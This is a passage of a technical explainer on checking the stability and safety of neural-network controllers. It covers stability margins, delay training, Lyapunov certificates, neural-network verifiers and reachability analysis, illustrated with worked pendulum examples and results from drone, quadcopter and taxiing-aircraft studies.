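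|---|---|---|
| Roll error | 1.268 | 1.630 |
| Pitch error | −3.320 | −1.081 |
| Accumulated roll error | −0.005 | 0.052 |
| Accumulated pitch error | 0.006 | −0.052 |
| Roll rate | −0.008 | −0.024 |
| Pitch rate | 0.223 | 0.031 |

The policy reacts about three times as strongly as ArduPlane to a pitch error and about seven times as strongly to the pitch rate. Reacting to the pitch rate damps the motion, which agrees with the flights, in which the drone's pitch oscillated less under the policy. Bøhn and colleagues conclude that the gains are similar overall and that this increases trust in the policy.

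The gains on the accumulated errors are small and have the opposite sign to ArduPlane's. Taken literally, they would make a lasting error worse. The policy's sum of past errors shrinks by 1 percent per step, so under a constant error it levels off at 100 times that error. For roll, it would then contribute −0.5 per unit of error, against 1.268 from the error itself, cancelling about 40 percent of the correction. This might seem to explain the steady error the drone showed in flight.

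Bøhn and colleagues warn against reading these two values this way. The response to the accumulated error follows a roughly cubic curve, which slopes in the expected direction except in a small region around level flight. A straight line fitted over a wider range would describe it better. They suspect instead that the larger errors in flight pushed the network's hyperbolic tangents towards their limits, so that the accumulated error had little further effect.

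The other slopes also need careful interpretation because the roll angle enters the network twice, by itself and as part of the roll error, much as the pitch rate did in van Zijl's control law. The policy's initial reaction to a new target depends only on the slope for the error, but its reaction to a gust also depends on the slope for the angle.

The policy also receives its own previous commands, and these had the strongest influence on the next one. Suppose a controller computes

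command = 0.8 × previous command − 0.4 × error

This controller's slope for the error is −0.4, but if the error persists, the command builds up to −2 times the error. A table of single-step slopes would understate the controller's response to slow changes by a factor of five. To calculate a margin for the drone, an engineer would have to include the past commands and measurements as state variables and combine the result with a model of the aircraft. Bøhn and colleagues note that the accumulated errors and past data limit what their analysis can establish.

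They also found that the policy, unlike ArduPlane, does not reduce its response at higher speed. Control surfaces become more effective as the air flows faster, roughly with the square of the speed, so the effect of each command about doubles between the cruising speed of 18 metres a second and the top starting speed in training, 26. That alone would use up a gain margin of 6 dB. The policy had flown at such speeds in simulation, but its margin in cruise does not apply to fast flight.

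All of the analysis came after the flights. It helped explain a policy that already flew well, but it did not predict the oscillation or the steady error.

### Steady error against margin

Some steady error may be the price of a better margin. Bøhn and colleagues argue against accumulating the error inside the innermost controller, because this necessarily reduces the phase margin. The pendulum shows how large the effect can be. Add a third term to its original policy:

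command = −(2 × angle + angular rate + 0.3 × accumulated angle)

Under a constant push of 0.1, the rod now returns to upright instead of resting at a lean of 0.1. But the phase margin falls from 30 to 22 degrees, and the delay margin from 0.45 to 0.35 time units. The accumulated angle lags behind the angle, so it reduces the lead that the rate provides.

On the drone, a slower outer loop could accumulate the error. When ArduPlane's guidance system supplied the roll and pitch targets, the drone completed its square course because that system corrected for the offset.

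### Training with delay

Many researchers now include delay in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* describes the common method of drawing a new random delay for each run, so the policy has to do well over a range of delays. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a collection of robustness tests, separates late measurements, late commands and irregular step lengths because each disturbs the loop at a different point.

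*FlightBench* (2024) tested drone policies in software that delayed their commands by about 45 milliseconds. Training with random delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds raised success and progress along the course by more than 50 percent for two methods. When training a network to fly an acrobatic drone, *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averaged its outputs over an 80-millisecond window that ended 4 to 36 milliseconds in the past. This imitates both a sluggish response and a pure delay.

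Policies can also tolerate some delay without such training. The robot arm in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* moved smoothly with its normal latency of 40 milliseconds, about 5 of which came from the network's own computation. When the researchers slowed that computation to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered and its performance dropped sharply. The delay margin was somewhere between the normal and slowed settings, but the researchers had to degrade the robot's performance to learn this.

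Another approach compensates for the delay outside the policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026), the policy learns without delay. During operation, a Smith predictor uses a model of the plant to estimate what the measurements would be without the delay, so the quality of the compensation depends on the model. The paper also gives a condition under which a related loop is stable for any delay. The pendulum cannot meet such a condition, because with a long enough delay the rod falls before the first correction arrives.

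Training with delay produces a policy that works at the delays used in training, but it does not measure how close the policy is to instability. A policy that works at a long delay may also fail at a shorter one. A network that receives past measurements can learn to extrapolate by a fixed time, which would be too far if the real delay were shorter. This problem did not affect Bøhn and colleagues' drone, whose real delay they believe to be well below 100 milliseconds.

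### Guaranteed margins

A stricter approach allows only policies for which a computer can prove a margin. In *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022) required proof only of stability. After each training update, their program moved the weights to a nearby set for which it could prove that the loop settles. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) extended the method to margins, which aerospace regulators commonly require.

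They use the disk margin, which allows gain and phase to change at the same time. A loop can have large gain and phase margins and still become unstable under a tiny combination of the two. In its symmetric form, the disk margin multiplies the command by

(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), for every complex number δ of magnitude less than α

A real δ changes only the gain, an imaginary δ changes only the phase, and other values change both. A loop that tolerates a larger α is more robust. Junnarkar and colleagues required α = 0.353, which covers gain factors from 0.70 to 1.43 (3 dB) and phase lags of up to 20 degrees. The pendulum's original policy tolerates α up to 0.47 and the tenfold policy up to 1.47, but a good disk margin does not imply a good delay margin either. A phase margin of 20 degrees allows a delay of 0.31 time units at the original policy's crossover frequency and only 0.035 at the tenfold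 policy's.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. A reinforcement learning update changes the weights to raise the reward.
2. The program looks for a proof that the new controller has the required margin. If it finds none, it replaces the weights with nearby ones for which a proof exists.

The proof uses only a few facts about the network, chiefly that each unit's output lies between zero and its input. This is true of both rectified linear units and hyperbolic tangents, so one proof covers many networks. But the program also rejects some safe controllers.

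The test used a cart carrying a flexible rod, with a maximum possible reward of 4,000. Networks without any guarantee earned about 3,000 and the network with the guaranteed margin about 2,250, so the guarantee reduced the reward by about a quarter. A linear controller with the same guarantee earned about 1,500. The paper gives no margins for the unconstrained networks, so the result does not show how fragile they were. The proof also assumes a rigid rod, while training and testing used the flexible one. The guarantee applies to the flexible rod only if its bending stays within the changes that the margin allows.

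The method's successor, described by Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, handles limited commands. They consider a pendulum whose motor can deliver only 2 percent more torque than is needed to hold the rod horizontal, and they allow the actual torque to differ from the command by up to 25 percent at any moment. During training, their program searches for states that violate the stability condition and adjusts the controller and the proof together. After training, a separate program bounds the network's output over small boxes of states to check that no violation remains outside a tiny region around upright, which it does not check.

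The result is a set of starting angles and rates from which the rod stays under control despite the torque error. The set has an area of 8.1 (radians times radians per second). A proof that uses only rough bounds on the nonlinear parts, as the 2024 method does, gives an area of 0.80. Most of the gain came from the better checking program, which already certified an area of 6.0 for the starting controller. Training and checking took nearly two hours, compared with about two seconds for the older type of proof.

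The controller is guaranteed to tolerate a gain error of about 2 dB, down from 3 dB in 2024, but the proof now includes the motor's limit and the true effect of gravity at large angles. The proof does not cover delay, because it allows only torque errors that are a fraction of the present command, so the error must be zero when the command is zero. A delayed motor still applies the earlier torque when the command passes through zero.

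## Stability certificates: proving that a region of states is safe to start from

A closed loop's region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which it returns to its equilibrium. The starting angles and rates that Junnarkar and colleagues certified are a cautious estimate of this region for their pendulum. Engineers can use eigenvalues to show that such a region exists, but not how far it extends. To prove that particular states belong to it, they look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory until the system comes to rest. The function and the proof together form a stability certificate.

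### Why a falling quantity proves stability

A function V of the state is a Lyapunov function on a region around the equilibrium if it meets two conditions there:

- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state.
- V falls along every trajectory, except at the equilibrium itself. In continuous time this means ∂V/∂x × f(x, π(x)) < 0, where f describes the plant and π is the policy. In discrete time it means V(next state) < V(state).

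Suppose both conditions hold on a level set, which here means all states where V is at most some number c, and suppose this set is bounded. Every trajectory that starts in the set then approaches the equilibrium:

1. To leave the set, the trajectory would need V to rise above c. V only falls, so the trajectory stays inside forever.
2. V can't fall below zero, so it levels off at some value L.
3. If L were positive, the trajectory would spend all its time among states with V between L and c. The equilibrium is not one of them, so V falls there at some minimum rate m or faster. It would drop below L within a time of (c − L)/m, which contradicts step 2.
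4. L is therefore zero, and only the equilibrium has V = 0.

Engineers check the conditions one state at a time, without simulating any trajectory, yet the conclusion covers all future time. In discrete time the state moves in jumps, so if engineers have checked the conditions only inside a box, they must also show that no jump from the level set leads out of the box.

### A certificate for the pendulum

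For the pendulum with its original policy, take

V = 1.5 × angle² + angle × rate + rate²

This equals (rate + angle/2)² + 1.25 × angle², so it is positive except at upright. Within the torque limit, the acceleration is −angle − rate, and the chain rule gives

rate of change of V = (3 × angle + rate) × rate − (angle + 2 × rate) × (angle + rate) = −angle² − rate²

The result is negative everywhere except at upright. The formula for the acceleration holds only while 2 × angle + rate lies between −1 and 1, so the certified region cannot extend past the states where the command reaches its limit. The level sets of V are ellipses, and the largest one that fits within this limit has V equal to about 0.357. It touches the limit at an angle of 0.43 and a rate of 0.14. At zero rate the condition is 1.5 × angle² ≤ 0.357, which certifies starting angles up to 0.49.

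Integrated gradients gave nearly the same scores at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6). V is 0.315 in the first state, which the certificate covers, and 1.26 in the second, from which the rod falls.

The certificate is conservative. No controller with this torque limit can bring the rod back from rest beyond 1, but the policy succeeds from rest at any smaller angle, about twice the certified range. Some of the gap comes from stopping at saturation. With the command held at −1, the rate of change of V is

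rate² + 5 × angle × rate + angle² − angle − 2 × rate

In the saturated states this stays negative while V is below 0.622. The same V therefore certifies starts from rest up to 0.64, including the state (0.6, 0), where the policy's gradient is zero. Certifying a larger region would require a V with differently shaped level sets.

A state where V is falling can still be unsafe to start from. At an angle of 1.2, with the rod swinging back at a rate of 0.1, V is falling, but gravity stops the rod at about 1.17 and pulls it down. The proof doesn't apply to this state because it lies outside every level set on which V falls throughout.

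A certificate also gives a loose bound on where the rod can go on its way to upright. If the rod starts at rest at an angle of 0.4, V starts at 0.24, and no state with V ≤ 0.24 has an angle beyond 0.44 on either side. The rod actually swings only 0.07 past upright, so it would miss a wall at 0.1 on the far side. The certificate can't prove this because its bound extends to 0.44, but a computation of the reachable states could.

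### Looking for V

Reinforcement learning often supplies a candidate for V, because many training methods also learn a value function, an estimate of the return from each state. With costs in place of rewards, it can be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, explain that discounting can spoil this candidate. The discounted cost satisfies

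value now = cost of this step + γ × value at the next state

The value therefore falls only when the cost of the step exceeds (1 − γ) × value now, which nothing in the training guarantees.

Long and colleagues use a one-variable example in which next state = 2 × state + command and each step costs state² + command². The policy with the lowest discounted cost stabilises this system only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.3, that policy lets the state grow by 8 percent a step. An earlier test adds a quadratic correction to the value function and requires the resulting function, V, to fall at every step. It proves stability only for γ above 0.809. Long and colleagues let V rise at some steps as long as a weighted average of its values over the next few steps is lower than its present value. Looking two steps ahead lowers the bound to 0.623, and looking further brings it close to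 1/3. In this example, choosing V = state² would prove stability for every γ above 1/3, so the gap comes from the test. For neural policies, where nobody knows such a simple V, Long and colleagues train a second network to supply the correction.

Other researchers train V from the start as a network of its own, usually together with the policy. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, proceed as follows:

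1. The policy network learns to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator. Without this start, joint training often fails to converge.
2. With the policy fixed, the network for V learns to meet the conditions at sampled states.
3. Both networks train together. At regular intervals, a gradient search looks for counterexamples, the states where V rises most, and adds them to the training data.
4. A verifier tries to prove the conditions for the whole region. If it fails, it returns the states that caused trouble, and step 3 starts again.

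One of their designs makes V positive by construction, so only the second condition needs a proof. It sets V to half the squared distance between a network's output at the current state and its output at the equilibrium, and uses a type of network that never gives two different states the same output.

Manganaris and colleagues call the search in step 3 falsification. It is good at finding violations, but failing to find any does not guarantee that there are none. The choice of states to search also matters more as the number of state variables grows. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) certified a region for the cart-pole system (a pole balanced on a moving cart) that filled less than 1 percent of the training domain, so random samples would almost always land outside it. Using a theorem by Zubov, they train V to approximate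 a function that is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction and rises to 1 at its edge. They use the current V to estimate where the edge lies and draw samples from both sides of it.

Some researchers use a Lyapunov function in training without producing a certificate. *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) adds a term to the training objective that favours low values of a candidate Lyapunov function V. With this term, the angle-of-attack error shrank slightly faster in simulated flight. But V rose during the first seconds of learning, and a flight record gives its value along only one trajectory.

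### Proving the condition over boxes

Because the region contains infinitely many states, a program divides it into boxes and computes an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each box. If the bound is negative, the program has proved the condition for every state in that box.

The pendulum shows how this works. Take the box with angles from 0.2 to 0.3 and rates from 0 to 0.06, and bound the two products in the rate of change of V separately:

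- (3 × angle + rate) × rate is at most 0.96 × 0.06 = 0.058.
- (angle + 2 × rate) × (angle + rate) is at least 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The upper bound on the difference is 0.018, which is positive, so this box remains unproved even though the true value never rises above −0.04. The bound is loose because it takes the rate as 0.06 in one product and 0 in the other. Splitting the box at a rate of 0.03 gives tighter bounds. The bound is 0.93 × 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.012 in the lower half and 0.96 × 0.06 − 0.26 × 0.23 = −0.002 in the upper half. Both are negative, which proves the condition for the whole box. Programmers call this method of splitting and bounding again branch-and-bound.

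For neural networks, the leading tool is a program called α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain for control engineers. It avoids some of the looseness by using straight lines as bounds instead of single numbers. Suppose the input z of a rectified linear unit lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the unit outputs either 0 or z throughout, and no approximation is necessary. Otherwise

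α × z ≤ output ≤ u × (z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The program starts from the final expression, such as V(state) − V(next state), and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the state remains. The result is a linear function of the state that never exceeds the expression, and its minimum over a box lies at a corner. This bound propagation takes about as long as computing a gradient. It also accounts for quantities depending on the same input, which the calculation with two separate products did not.

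Smaller boxes help because the lines fit more closely and more units keep the same sign throughout the box. The program usually splits a box along the dimension where slope times width is largest, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

Level sets are not boxes, so Li and colleagues' tutorial rewrites the condition. For every state in a surrounding box, one of these must hold:

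- V(state) ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the set under study.
- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(state) and the next state is still in the box.

Here κ is a small positive number that sets a minimum speed of convergence. The program verifies the statement, falsifies it with a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Close to the equilibrium, the fall in V approaches zero and numerical bounds can't establish its sign, so most programs exclude a small neighbourhood. They prove that the state enters this neighbourhood or, with suitable extra conditions, that it also stays there. Eigenvalues can help cover the excluded neighbourhood. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), which certifies a controller for a magnetically levitated iron ball, uses the solver dReal for the wider region and eigenvalues near the equilibrium.

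### How large a system can be

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, put the verifier's bounds into the training objective. During training, their program keeps a list of boxes of states, lowers the bound on each, and splits those it can't yet verify. The final verification starts from this list. The table gives their results, with each certified region as a share of the box of states they studied.

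| System | State variables | Certified share | Time to prove | Boxes in the final proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 1.8 s | 12 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 79% | 2.2 s | 14,196 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 8% | 2.7 s | 17,940 |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | 6 | 1% | 49 s | 154 million |
| The same, with an estimated state | 8 | 0.1% | 0.8 hours | 2.7 billion |

The weak motor has the same torque limit as Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum. In the last row, the controller works from an estimate of the state, so the estimation errors become extra state variables. The shares are small partly because of dimension, since a box that spans half of each range in six dimensions fills only 1.6 percent of the volume. But the box studied in the last row is itself small, with positions and angles close to hovering.

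These results are a large improvement on the best earlier method. For the quadcopter with a known state, that method took 1.1 hours and certified a region 16 times smaller. For the one with an estimated state, it took 8.9 hours and certified a region 164 times smaller.

Continuous time makes the proof harder because the condition multiplies the slope of V by the velocity of the state, and products are hard to bound. Li and colleagues (2025) verified a continuous-time pendulum in 3.6 seconds, compared with 25 minutes for dReal. Cart-pole took them 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. For the quadcopter with six state variables, 58 hours of computation proved only that trajectories never leave one small level set.

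Many controllers are far larger than this. The stored measurements in Bøhn and colleagues' drone policy would alone add more than a hundred state variables. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has handled only low-dimensional systems and that verification may still fail after training.

### When no proof appears

A controller can be safe even when an attempted proof fails. For the pendulum, the candidate V = 2 × angle² + rate² fails because it rises at 0.02 per time unit when the angle is 0.2 and the rate is 0.1. The rod still returns to upright from that state, as the earlier V proves.

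The same thing happens with trained networks. Li and colleagues trained controllers for a three-dimensional quadcopter with 12 state variables. Long searches kept finding states where V rose, so no certificate was possible. But when they simulated more than a million trajectories from random states in the proposed region, every one converged. In a separate test on cart-pole and the planar quadcopter, they left out the second stage of training, which removes counterexamples. All the resulting controllers passed the trajectory test but failed a search for counterexamples, which is a weaker test than a proof.

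A counterexample is still useful because engineers can simulate the machine from that state. If the machine diverges, they have found a real failure. If it recovers, the problem is with V, and they can retrain V or allow it to rise briefly, as Long and colleagues do. Simulation separates many false alarms from real failures, but not all, since each run covers one starting state and a limited time. If a million random starts all succeed, the share of failing starts is below about 3 in a million with 95 percent confidence, but there could still be a thin set of bad states.

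Finding a certificate is strong evidence that the loop won't diverge or keep oscillating from the certified states, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it will.

### When the model is wrong

A certificate is a proof about the equations that model a machine, and the machine may behave differently. The pendulum's delay margin is 0.45 time units, so a delay of 0.5 makes it unstable and the rod falls. The certificate is still valid, because the V above is a correct Lyapunov function for the equations without delay.

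The model can also be simplified to suit the verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on the stability of a neural quadcopter controller. The benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so that rectified linear units are the only nonlinear parts. A program that solves the benchmark therefore proves a result only about the approximating network. Extending the result to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error, and extending it to a real quadcopter would also require a bound on the error in those equations.

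Engineers can include such bounds in the proof. Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a condition for a disturbance w, such as a gust, whose size ψ(w) never exceeds v. For every state with V ≤ ρ and every permitted w, the next state must remain in the box and satisfy

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(state) + ψ(w)

If v is at most κ × ρ, the right-hand side is at most (1 − κ) × ρ + κ × ρ = ρ, so no permitted disturbance can drive the state out of the set. The verifier treats w as additional inputs, which adds dimensions to the boxes.

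The pendulum's certificate still holds under several errors of this kind. Suppose an outside torque on the rod varies arbitrarily between −0.1 and 0.1. V still falls wherever it exceeds 0.09, so the rod stays in the certified set and ends up in the smaller set where V ≤ 0.09. The proof can no longer show that the rod settles upright, because a constant push leaves it leaning. The same V also works if the coefficient of gravity, nominally 1, is anywhere between 0 and 1.6, even if it changes during the motion. The actual limit for a constant coefficient is 2, so robustness proofs can be conservative too.

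A robust certificate answers the objection well for errors within its bounds, but it doesn't cover errors that nobody included. The bounds have to come from measurements of the machine.

### Stability of the actions alone

Li and Maulik (2026), in *SALSA-RL*, avoid the need for a plant model by studying how the commands evolve. They restructure the policy so that each command develops from the previous one:

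1. An encoder network turns the previous command into a list of numbers z, usually longer than the command itself.
2. A second network reads the measured state and outputs a matrix A.
3. The list changes to z + Az.
4. A decoder network turns the new list into the next command.

They then compute the spectral radius of I + A, which is the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, where I is the identity matrix. If it is below 1, z would shrink to zero over many steps with A held fixed, and they call the action dynamics locally stable. In places the paper uses the spectral radius of A alone, which can be below 1 even when z grows. For example, with a single variable and A = 0.5, the radius of A is 0.5, but z grows by half at each step.

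On a pendulum that had to swing up from the bottom, the radius began above 1 and dropped below 1 as the rod came to rest upright. On cart-pole, it stayed close to 1 while the policy balanced the pole. On a simulated lunar lander that had to hover, one of the four runs shown ended in a crash, and the radius was high before it. Li and Maulik report that spikes in the radius consistently came several steps before crashes in this task, while the lander's motion still looked normal and its thrust was within limits. They suggest, plausibly, that z can reveal that the policy is relying on saturation because the decoded command has a limit but z does not.

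This is evidence that the radius is a useful warning signal, but a threshold of 1 doesn't separate safe runs from unsafe ones. The other three landers also passed through states with a high radius before they steadied, and Li and Maulik expect values above 1 in normal walking.

A low radius does not prove that the machine is stable either, and the paper makes this distinction explicitly. Suppose a policy halves its previous command at every step, whatever the state. The radius is 0.5 everywhere, but the motor soon does almost nothing and the pendulum falls. The matrix A comes from the policy alone, so the earlier argument about two plants also applies to it. A Lyapunov function can prove stability because it must decrease along the combined motion of policy and plant, which is also why it requires a model.

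## Reachability analysis: every state the controller can lead to

A rod released at 0.4 never swings as far as 0.1 past upright, but the pendulum's certificate couldn't rule out a collision with a wall there. Reachability analysis answers such questions by following sets of states instead of single trajectories.

The forward reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time if it starts in a chosen set. The backward reachable set contains every starting state from which the closed loop is in a chosen target region at that time. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses either kind to prove safety. A controller is safe over a number of steps if no forward set overlaps the forbidden region, or if no backward set of the forbidden region overlaps the starting set. The forward calculation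 usually takes less computation, because the starting set is much smaller than the whole state space. If the proof fails, the backward sets show which starting states could lead to the forbidden region.

Programs can rarely compute reachable sets exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the true one. If this larger set doesn't overlap the forbidden region, the true set doesn't either. If it does, the controller may be unsafe, or the overlap may contain only states the system can't reach.

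When a set is supposed to contain only good states, any error must make it too small rather than too large. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) deliberately make their backward sets too small, so that from every state in them some permitted command leads safely towards the target. They then train a network to steer a simulated car through these sets.

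### One step of the pendulum

Suppose the pendulum starts with an angle between 0.3 and 0.4 and a rate between 0 and 0.1. Euler's method advances it by 0.1 time units:

new angle = angle + 0.1 × rate

new rate = rate + 0.1 × (angle + command)

The new angle lies between 0.3 and 0.41. To find the new rate, a simple program might first bound the command, which lies between −0.9 and −0.6, and then combine the extremes:

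lowest new rate = 0 + 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.9) = −0.06

highest new rate = 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.08

Neither value can occur. The lowest one combines an angle of 0.3 and a rate of 0 with a command that the policy issues only at 0.4 and 0.1. Inserting the policy's formula before taking extremes avoids this:

new rate = rate + 0.1 × (angle − 2 × angle − rate) = 0.9 × rate − 0.1 × angle

This lies between −0.04 and 0.06, and the rod can reach both ends. The first interval is 40 percent wider, even though the bounds on the command were exact, because it was computed without tracking which command belongs to which state. To retain more of this information, Li and colleagues apply α,β-CROWN's linear bounds to the whole expression for the next state.

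Euler's method ignores acceleration when it updates the angle, which here adds an error of up to about 0.0025. A proof about the continuous motion has to include a bound on this error.

### How slack grows and how to reduce it

Each step starts from the set computed in the previous step, so any excess carries over. The table shows the widths of the angle and rate intervals after five steps. Both intervals were 0.1 wide at the start.

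| Method | Angle | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| True set | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Boxes, with the policy's formula inserted | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Boxes, with the command bounded separately | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The second method still overestimates the reachable set because a box can't represent a tilted set. After one step, the true set is a parallelogram with corners at (0.3, −0.03), (0.4, −0.04), (0.41, 0.05) and (0.31, 0.06). The box around it also contains (0.3, 0.06), which the rod can't reach, and the method carries this state into the next step along with the reachable ones. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. The true set loses 9 percent of its area at every step, while the sides of the boxes eventually grow by about 6 percent per step. By the 20th step, the box extends to an angle of −0.13, so the method can't rule out a collision with the wall.

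A zonotope is a shape that can tilt. It contains every point reached by starting at a centre and adding a set of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The pendulum's starting box has its centre at (0.35, 0.05) and the vectors (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). A linear step transforms the centre and each vector. After one step, the centre is (0.355, 0.01) and the vectors are (0.05, −0.005) and (0.005, 0.045), which describe the parallelogram above. Repeating this for 100 steps shows that the pendulum swings no more than about 0.08 past upright from any starting state in the box, so the rod misses the wall in the Euler model.

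For nonlinear systems, where linear steps are not enough, a Taylor model represents the present state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. For example, the gravity term for a real pendulum contains the sine of its angle. The polynomial angle − angle³/6 approximates this sine to within 0.0001 for angles between −0.4 and 0.4 radians, but only to within 0.06 between −1.5 and 1.5. Multiplying two Taylor models also multiplies each error interval by the range of the other polynomial, so errors can grow quickly in long calculations.

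Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, limit this growth by folding a large error interval back into the polynomial part and tracking it there in later steps. They analyse a planar quadcopter with six state variables and a cart-pole with four, and prove that each comes close to its target within five seconds from a range of starting states. Their controllers are short optimisation programs that run at every step, rather than neural networks.

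Splitting the starting set also helps. If the simple program divides the pendulum's box into four and bounds the command in each part, the new rates range from −0.05 to 0.07, which removes half the slack. But halving the range of every state variable produces 4 boxes for two variables, 64 for six and over a million for twenty.

### Polynomials that fit the whole set

A Taylor polynomial matches a function and its derivatives at one point. For many functions, the series converges only within a fixed distance of that point, and beyond it, extra terms make the fit worse. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function at points spread over the whole set. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a tenth-degree Taylor polynomial with its error bound gives a range 30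 million times too wide, while the Chebyshev version gives one 1.3 times too wide.

They tested both the Taylor and Chebyshev calculations on two simulated oscillators, keeping everything else in the program the same. The oscillators had to stay within 3.2 units of the target for 100 steps and finish within 0.5, and all 50,000 simulated trajectories did. From a fairly wide starting set, the Taylor calculation's bounds grew too large to be useful after 17 steps on one system and 21 on the other, so the result was "unknown". The Chebyshev calculation proved both systems safe.

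The advantage in closed loops is usually smaller than this comparison suggests. With Chebyshev polynomials, the largest starting set the program could handle was 7 to 22 percent wider for the oscillators and a pendulum, and 5 percent wider for a neural cruise control. It was 34 and 67 percent wider for two neural controllers that steady a cart on a spring with a rotating weight. Both methods proved the required property on the published versions of these neural benchmarks, which have narrower starting sets.

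The main remaining obstacle, as in the pendulum example, was that the program put part of its result back into a box at each step. This added slack that a better polynomial can't remove. In one family of tests, the true sets stayed small and shrank towards a point, but the computed sets exploded once the box was about one unit wide.

### When no command can help

Some failures become unavoidable long before they are visible. For the pendulum, algebra gives the exact limit. Let s = angle + rate. The angle changes at the rate, and the rate changes at angle + command, so

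rate of change of s = rate + angle + command = s + command

The command can't go below −1, so s changes at a rate of at least s − 1:

1. If s equals 1, the strongest possible braking only holds it there, and anything weaker lets it rise.
2. If s is greater than 1, the excess grows at least as fast as e^t, whatever the motor does.
3. At upright, s is zero. A rod that has reached s = 1 can therefore never return.

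The same holds for s = −1 on the other side. Recovery is always possible between these limits, because the motor can bring s to zero and then switch off, letting the rod coast to upright.

At (0.6, 0.6), s is 1.2, so the rod cannot recover, although the relevance scores for that state look sensible. At (0.6, 0.3), the policy issues the same command of −1, but s is 0.9 and the rod recovers.

Checking the command in one state at a time can't reveal this difference either. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this step-wise verification and describes it as the most mature class of tools for such policies. These tools can prove, for example, that the policy always pushes left when the rod leans far to the right, but the rod still falls from (0.6, 0.6), where the policy does push left.

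A policy can also fail from a recoverable state. Suppose the rod leans to the left at −1 and swings back at a rate of 1.9, so that s is 0.9. Full braking would save it, but the policy's formula gives −(2 × −1 + 1.9) = 0.1, a slight push in the direction of motion. After about 0.11 time units, s passes 1 while the rod is still on the left. The rod then swings through upright and falls to the right. So the backward reachable set of a particular policy can be larger than the set of states that no controller could save.

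### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Few machines allow such a short proof. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the limit numerically, usually on a grid of states. It starts with a margin, the distance from a state to the forbidden region, which is negative inside that region. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that the machine will have at any time up to the horizon, if the commands are the best possible and the disturbances the worst possible. The calculation runs backwards in time:

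1. At the horizon, the safety value of every state is its margin.
2. One short step earlier, it is the smaller of the state's margin and the safety value that the best command guarantees at the next step against every disturbance.
3. Repeat the second step until the starting time.

The backward reachable tube is the set of states whose safety value is zero or less. From these states, the worst disturbance can force the machine into the forbidden region before the horizon. As the time steps shrink, the rule becomes a partial differential equation related to the one Hamilton and Jacobi used in mechanics.

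To examine a trained policy, the program uses the policy's command instead of the best one. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) extends this to machines that estimate their position from a camera. The policy receives the true state plus an error, which an imaginary opponent chooses within fixed bounds at every moment. The program can calculate the most harmful error exactly if the policy is simple. For a neural network, it uses α,β-CROWN to bound the commands that the permitted errors can produce, then lets the opponent choose any command within those bounds.

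### An aircraft and a rover that misjudge where they are

In Lin and colleagues' first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a formula with two gains converts these estimates into a turning rate. The researchers measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a grid of about a million points.

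Starting on the centreline, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds when the bounds covered 99.68 percent of the observed errors. When they covered 99.7 percent, the worst errors could drive it off the runway, although other gains kept it safe. The calculation also showed how poorly chosen gains fail. If the gain on sideways position is too high, the aircraft overcorrects when its position estimate is wrong. If the gain on heading is too high, the aircraft drifts off course while its estimates show it aligned with the centreline.

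Roughly 3 in 1,000 simulated images produced an error outside the bounds, and real images might produce more. But a single large error may do no harm, because the proof holds even if the error is the worst permitted at every moment.

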